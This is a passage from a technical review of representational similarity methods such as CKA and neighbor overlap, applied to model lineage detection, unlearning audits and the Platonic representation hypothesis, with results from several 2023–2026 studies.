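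Linear CKA can help detect copied models because it stays the same when neurons are reordered or rotated. With matching changes to the weights, these operations would disguise a copy from anyone who compares the weights directly. Further training also tends to preserve much of the representations' structure. Yang and colleagues found a CKA of 0.983 between layers at the same depth in two models of the same lineage, JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, which differ in width and depth, the figure was 0.684.

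These averages are well separated, but in the middle layers the two Qwen3 models scored 0.98 on average, as high as models of the same lineage, because of a few dominant neurons. A test that used only the middle layers, or the highest score on the map, could therefore mistake the effect of these neurons for shared ancestry. A model can also drift far from its parent. After the supervised fine-tuning by Shenfeld and colleagues, the model's nearest-neighbor similarity to its known parent was only 0.56.

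The right way to test whether a suspect model descends from a possible parent is to compare it with models of similar size that are known to have no shared ancestry, scored on the same texts. The shuffling test used for null baselines is unsuitable because it tests whether two models have anything in common, and independently trained language models usually do. With 19 reference models, a suspect that is also independent has a 1 in 20 chance of resembling the possible parent most closely. This calculation treats the suspect and the references as interchangeable, so references from a different company or with different training data would make the test unreliable.

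A developer could also defeat the test by retraining a copied model. Davari and colleagues retrained image networks to produce arbitrary CKA maps with almost no loss of accuracy, and the same approach might work on language models. The test can also wrongly suggest copying, because a developer can train a model to match another's activations, as Yang and colleagues did, without copying any of its weights. A high CKA is therefore a reason to look further into a model's origin, but a low one does not rule out copying.

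### Did unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making weapons, while keeping its other abilities. A model that no longer answers questions on the topic may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped using it. If the knowledge remains, a new prompt or a little further training could bring it back. Using CKA to compare the model's activations before and after unlearning can wrongly suggest either that the knowledge is gone or that it remains.

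Suppose unlearning makes the model add the same large vector to its activations whenever the forbidden topic comes up, which disrupts the later layers. All the knowledge is still there, and subtracting the vector would make it usable again. If only some of the test texts are about the topic, a large enough vector can bring CKA between the model before and after unlearning close to 0, as can any large shift in the activations for a group of inputs. If all the texts are about the topic, CKA is exactly 1, because centering removes the same vector from every input's activations.

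A low CKA score on mixed texts and a high score within the topic suggest that unlearning moved the topic's representations elsewhere without rearranging them relative to one another. Someone who computed only the mixed score would wrongly conclude that unlearning had destroyed them.

A high score within the topic does not prove the knowledge survived, however. Deleting one of 100 directions of equal variance lowers CKA only to √(99/100) ≈ 0.995, even if that direction carried every fact in question. In the system prompt experiments, safety prompts rarely lowered CKA below 0.95, yet Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier to identify the type of prompt from the change it caused in the activations. The classifier was at least 85% accurate at every layer and 97.8% on average, compared with 21% for guessing.

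Testing whether the model still holds the facts requires other methods alongside CKA. A probe trained on a layer's activations can show whether the answers are still readable there. Relearning, in which the unlearned model is briefly trained on some of the forgotten facts and then tested on facts left out of that training, gives more direct evidence. If accuracy on the left-out facts returns much faster than in a model that never learned them, the knowledge was probably hidden. CKA can then show which layers of the relearned model have moved back toward the original.

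## Do independently trained models arrive at the same representation?

A model and its fine-tuned copy start from the same weights, so we would expect them to represent text similarly. Models from different developers share no weights and only some of their training data. If they still represent text the same way, something else must be the cause, such as the task or the structure of language.

An early comparison, *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023), found large differences between the representations of 11 base models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon, Pythia and GPT-J. The models split text into tokens differently, so the paper compared only the last token of each prompt, at the last layer before the output. The prompts came from Winogrande, a commonsense test in which the model fills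 a gap in a sentence, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

The main analysis used four measures: the Procrustes distance, the average cosine between matching vectors after a rotation, the size of the difference between the two tables of pairwise similarities, and the Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbors. CKA and RSA were used only in a second analysis, which ignored shifts of the activations and gave similar results.

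The measures often disagreed about which models were unusual. On Winogrande, Falcon stood out under the Procrustes distance and the Jaccard similarity, while GPT-J and OPT seemed more unusual under the other two. The average rank correlation between the measures was 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval. The choice of text mattered as much, since the average rank correlation between results on the two data sets was only 0.34.

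Klabunde and colleagues concluded that representations do not seem to be universal. Their evidence shows more clearly how much the answer depends on the measure, because two of their four scores have no clear upper limit. If such a score gives all pairs of models about the same distance, the models may all be alike or all be different. CKA would also have been hard to interpret here, because HumanEval has only 164 problems. With so few inputs, two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons with equal variances have a plug-in CKA of about 0.96.

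### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that such differences shrink as models improve. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models trained on images and models trained on text converge on the same statistical model of the world that produced both. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows.

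"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect independently trained models to arrive at similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than work well for just a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models can also represent more functions, so if a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to find it than two small ones.

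One candidate for the common endpoint is a table of pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Two things that occur together eight times as often as chance predicts have an entry of ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that models converge on this table, because it may differ between text and images. Also, a layer with a few thousand neurons can reproduce a table for billions of items only if the table has a very simple structure.

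The first experiment by Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks in a varied benchmark had more similar representations, while weaker models' representations differed from one another. The second compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the images' captions, so matching rows of the two activation matrices came from the same image-caption pair.

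The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on commonsense questions and school mathematics. CLIP, which learns from images and captions together, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did, and fine-tuning it to classify images reduced the agreement.

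These results are based on mutual nearest-neighbor overlap with ten neighbors. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. The overlap was itself small. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports 0.135 for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 image-caption pairs, which means the two models shared an average of 1.35 of an input's ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. The hypothesis is therefore about the direction in which models are moving, and present models are still far from a common representation.

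### Rescoring the evidence

Larger language models usually have wider layers and more of them, and both raise the similarity score expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with scores calibrated by shuffling. They used 1,024 image-caption pairs, three families of language models and five of vision models, which gave 204 pairs of models. As in the original study, they compared all layers and kept the highest score.

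The layer widths ranged from about 190 to about 8,200 neurons, enough to affect plug-in CKA noticeably. If the neurons have equal variances, the null baseline between a vision layer of 768 neurons and a language layer is about 0.53 when the language layer has 2,048 neurons and about 0.62 when it has 8,192.

Gröger and colleagues then measured how closely each score followed the capability of the language model:

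| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Capability accounted for about 74% of the variation in linear CKA before calibration (0.86²) and about 20% afterward. The raw correlation of 0.86 does not contradict the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw with CKA, because a score can rise consistently with capability but only by a small amount.

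The drop from 0.86 to 0.45 may somewhat overstate the correction. Calibration sets every score below the chance threshold to 0, which erases differences between low-scoring pairs and can weaken a correlation. The 204 pairs are also drawn from far fewer models, so they are not independent observations. But both points also apply to the neighbor-based measures, which barely changed under the same calibration.

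After calibration, CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which responds mainly to the distances between close inputs, showed no agreement. The models' representations thus matched in which inputs are neighbors but not in how far apart those neighbors are. The same pattern appeared between language models and models trained on video. Neighbor overlap rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest video models.

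Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighborhoods, as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It is a weaker claim because two models with the same overall geometry necessarily have the same neighborhoods, but the converse is not true.

*Back into Plato's Cave* questions whether these neighborhoods are local. Among 1,024 varied images, the ten nearest neighbors of a car may include any other vehicle. With a larger collection, a vision model can find cars in the same pose and a language model can find captions about the same make of car, so the two sets of neighbors are both sensible but no longer overlap.

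To test this, the researchers searched for neighbors of the same 1,024 inputs in larger and larger collections. As the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap with ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbor per twelve inputs. With a single neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

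As in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, here at 1% of its size. The researchers conclude that images and text share broad categories but not finer structure. If so, the agreement that survived calibration is also fairly coarse, since ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are about 1%. Agreement rose much less with capability in a collection of a million inputs, and the rise leveled off for recent language models even in the original setup.

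### Agreement at different scales

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with one another, from BERT-style models and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used the second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens of each text. Their version of RSA can concentrate on nearby inputs:

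1. Compute the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each model, and rank all pairs from most to least similar.
2. Keep a pair only if one input is among the k nearest neighbors of the other in at least one of the two models.
3. Correlate the original ranks of the remaining pairs.

When the neighborhood size k covers all inputs, this measure is ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA). On web text, agreement between models was about 0.53 over all pairs, 0.31 when neighborhoods covered 20% of the inputs, and 0.10 when they covered 0.5%.

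This is compatible with the finding that only local agreement survives calibration, because Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla asked at what scale a given pair of models agrees best. Suppose two weak models have an agreement of 0.05 on near pairs and 0.53 overall, and two strong models have 0.15 and 0.53. Only local agreement has grown, but it is still lower than overall agreement in both cases. Wu and Khosla make this distinction themselves.

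Neighbor overlap ignores the order of the neighbors, but Wu and Khosla's score depends on the order of the distances between nearby inputs. Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with vision models, had already found that the models share neighbors without sharing distances. Wu and Khosla compared only language models.

The correlation could drop from 0.53 to 0.10 even if models are just as reliable about nearby inputs. Suppose each model's dissimilarities consist of a shared part with variance 1 and independent noise with variance 0.89. The correlation between the models is 1/1.89 ≈ 0.53. If the variance of the shared part falls to 0.1 among nearby pairs and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.1/0.99 ≈ 0.10. Including pairs that are close in only one of the two models lowers it further, because such pairs are often farther apart in the other.

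The method does not always produce a falling curve, however. In a simulation where clusters had the same internal arrangement in both models but different positions, local agreement was 1.00 and overall agreement was 0.14.

Wu and Khosla also tested what the overall agreement depends on by changing the text given to one model but not the other. If agreement depends on meaning, it should fall when the meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

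| Text given to the second model | Agreement with unchanged text | Agreement after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Same words in scrambled order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, shuffled | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Negation changed ("Nobody is riding…" to "A person is riding…") | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Changing who did what to whom had almost no effect on the agreement between the models, as when one was given a sentence saying that the president advised the doctor and the other a sentence saying that the doctor advised the president. So for such sentences, the agreement depends mostly on the shared words.

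When both models read the same text, their agreement was 0.38 for lists of real words and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Much of the agreement between language models therefore does not require meaningful text.

### Why neighbors could agree when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents an input approximately as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. They write the representation of an input X as

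f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the input has, and it is the only part that all models share. M gives the weight a model attaches to each attribute, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, the columns of A are the model's directions for the attributes, and η is noise from limited training data.

Suppose an image has four attributes. A second image shares the last three, and a third shares only the first. One model gives all four attributes a weight of 0.5, and another gives them weights of 0.64, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. If the directions are at right angles, there is no noise, and each model gives a shared attribute the same weight in both images, the similarities are as follows.

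| Similarity to the first image | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Second image (three shared attributes) | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Third image (one shared attribute) | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Both models place the second image closer, but by different amounts. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is small and the directions are nearly at right angles, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which inputs are close neighbors, but the distances still depend on each model's weights.

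They tested the idea on 30 sets of representations from text, image, multimodal and language models. They trained sparse autoencoders to replace each representation with a few active features out of 16,384 and compared the features by neighbor overlap. The overlap was usually higher for the features than for the original activations, especially between models of different modalities. Most exceptions were pairs of models trained on the same kind of data.

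Subtracting the mean and rescaling every vector to length 1 increased neighbor overlap for all pairs of models. Neighbor overlap usually relies on the cosine between vectors, which changes when all vectors shift in the same direction, so a large shared mean can hide real agreement. CKA already removes the mean, but the rescaling can still change its value.

A third test used single English words, ordered by frequency. Language models and text embedding models agreed more on common words, and their disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. Sampling error in simple estimates shrinks with the number of examples in the same way, so the result fits the idea that models differ partly because they have seen too few examples.

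Under the theory, CKA could also rise with width because wider layers have room for directions that are closer to right angles, so the attributes interfere less and the models become more similar. But calibration by shuffling the inputs removes only chance similarity, so a real increase should survive it, and most of the CKA trend did not. The explanation fits the neighbor-based results better. The models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, so the tests are weak evidence about the largest models.

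### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models that represent a problem similarly also answer it similarly. They used 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main analysis covered all 91 pairs of 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed linear CKA from the activations at the last token of each problem.

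| Problems included | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| The two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| The two models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Both were right | 0.897 |
| Both were wrong | 0.959 |
| One was right and one was wrong | 0.935 |

CKA was higher when the models disagreed, so on these problems a higher score did not indicate matching answers. This difference is less certain, because the groups contain different numbers of problems for each pair of models and the plug-in formula gives higher scores with fewer inputs. If the true CKA is 0.8 for both groups and the participation ratio is 100, the plug-in score is about 0.85 with 300 problems and 0.90 with 100. If the models disagreed on fewer problems than they agreed on, the number of inputs alone could produce a gap of this size. Debiased CKA would show whether the difference is real.

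Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. These groups are nearly the same size, so a difference in bias can explain very little of the gap. Neighbor overlap was also higher on the hard problems (0.645) than on the easy ones (0.584). The gap was about as large when the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

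The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for everyday situations, and reversed for mathematics, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to a correct calculation, so models that succeed in mathematics have to work alike, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The groups within a single benchmark are also smaller and may differ in size, which brings back the bias from the number of inputs.

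Similarity also depended strongly on the layer. The researchers trained a probe to predict from each layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly, and split each model at the first layer where the probe beat chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The researchers infer that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

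Another experiment tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answers would be right had 66% accuracy on other models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9%, so the shared signal is weak. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers on problems that all 14 models had solved (only five problems) and 5.5% on problems that at least ten had solved.

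Untrained copies of the models had a higher CKA with each other than the trained models did (0.864 versus 0.612), and a higher neighbor overlap (0.592 versus 0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture and that training makes the models less similar. Similarity between the input texts could also contribute, as Cui and colleagues found for image networks.

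Cárdenas Piepereit found the opposite for neighbor overlap. Between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, the overlap was 0.18 to 0.30 after training and 0.05 to 0.06 without it. He used short concepts and averaged over their tokens, whereas Usama and Chang used whole problems and a single token. The difference between trained and untrained models thus seems to depend on the inputs, and neither result shows how much of the similarity comes from training.

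### Moving activations from one model to another

A more direct test of compatibility is whether one model can use an activation vector transferred from another. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate the middle-layer activations of one model into those of another. For each of 20 new questions, he checked whether the translated vector was closest to the second model's own vector for the same question, which would happen 5% of the time by chance.

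The translation succeeded on 45% to 50% of the questions for all three pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which process text from left to right. It succeeded on 5%, no better than guessing, for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions.

He then inserted the translated vectors into the second model while it was generating text, and checked whether the result was closer to the original question than to the 19 others. As a control, he inserted the vector of an unrelated question. He ran 30 trials for each pair, using ten questions with three random seeds each.

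| Transfer | Translated vector matched the question | Match after inserting it | Match in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first transfer had a statistically significant effect, and that result is based on seven successes in 30 trials (p = 0.047 after correcting for the three tests). The three seeds for each question are also not fully independent. Even when the transfer worked, the vector conveyed only the general subject of the question, and the second model usually did not answer it. For example, after receiving the vector for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

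The failures with Mistral-7B show that a good translation between hidden states is not enough to predict an effect on the output. They do not prove that Mistral-7B's representations are incompatible with the others, because Cárdenas Piepereit used a compressed version of the model and replaced the activation at only one position and one layer, and another layer might have worked.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, had more success with final activations. They fitted a linear map from the final activations of one model to those of another, then used the second model's output head, which turns activations into word probabilities. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B was 70% accurate on its own and 68% accurate through Llama3-8B's output head. Llama3-8B fell from 58% on its own to 48% through Qwen2.5-7B's output head.

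Qwen2.5-7B's activations gave 68% accuracy when decoded by the output head of the much smaller Gemma3-270M, which reached only 22% on its own. The accuracy therefore comes from the model that processed the question, and the other model's head only has to decode the answer. Such transfers are possible even if the two models compute their answers in entirely different ways.

For longer texts, success depended mostly on whether the two models split text into the same tokens. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of matching tokens had a correlation of 0.898 with text quality. Human raters gave the better combinations 3.0 out of 5 and the better single models 4.5.

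Gorbett and Jana got 0% accuracy when they mapped activations from any layer before the last one or two, and they conclude that models are compatible only near the output. But their procedure appears to send the mapped activations straight to the output head, skipping the layers in between. Output heads are trained on final-layer activations, so this test could fail even if the two models' middle layers matched perfectly.

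The final layers worked here even though Usama and Chang found a CKA of only 0.274 in late layers. This is probably because a fitted linear map, unlike CKA, can make full use of low-variance directions that matter for predicting the next word.

### What defenders of convergence can answer

Defenders can reply that some low scores come from comparing the wrong activations. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene described in a caption and let it write 128 tokens. They averaged the final-layer activations over these tokens and compared them with DINOv2's representations of the images. Debiased CKA was 0.410, compared with 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt tokens instead.

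Debiasing rules out inflation from too few inputs, so language and vision models can show considerable global agreement on the same kind of data that Gröger and colleagues used. However, a high score for one language model doesn't restore the trend of scores rising with capability.

Another reply is that images and captions contain different information, so perfect agreement should not be expected. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example that touch can convey an object's shape but not its color. The difference in information could explain why vision and language models share broad categories but differ in the details, but it cannot explain the weak local agreement between language models given the same text.

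The hypothesis also concerns a trend, and most of these tests used models far smaller than today's largest, so better models might still converge. But the leveling off in *Back into Plato's Cave* counts against this, as does the gap between hard and easy problems, which hardly shrank at 70 billion parameters. Defenders who keep appealing to the next generation of models would need to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

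The findings on answers are easier to reconcile with the original hypothesis, which is about how models represent data. Two models can represent a problem similarly and still use different steps to solve it. Usama and Chang say that their results limit the hypothesis's scope without refuting it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, more basically, that measures based on covariance cannot establish what a representation is about. If an activation appears for horses and also for cows seen in poor light, its statistics do not determine whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse or badly lit cow", which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Two models could share both the activation and this ambiguity. The paper allows a weaker reading, in which models converge on the statistical structure of their data, but suggests that a stronger claim needs tests of how models use their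 representations.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied models that predict how an environment will change, which an agent can use to plan its actions. For several pairs of high-quality models, a simple mapping between their representations preserved planning performance, although the architecture limited which pairs this worked for.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares models by how their activations affect their outputs. For each word, it finds the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, or the corresponding class in an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fit. This also held between language and vision models. Rotating a word's direction into the text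 input of an image generator changed the object in the picture.

This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the rotation makes predictions about new words and has a visible effect on another model. But this evidence concerns the directions that lead to single words or classes. Two models could share all of these directions and still choose different words when answering the same question.
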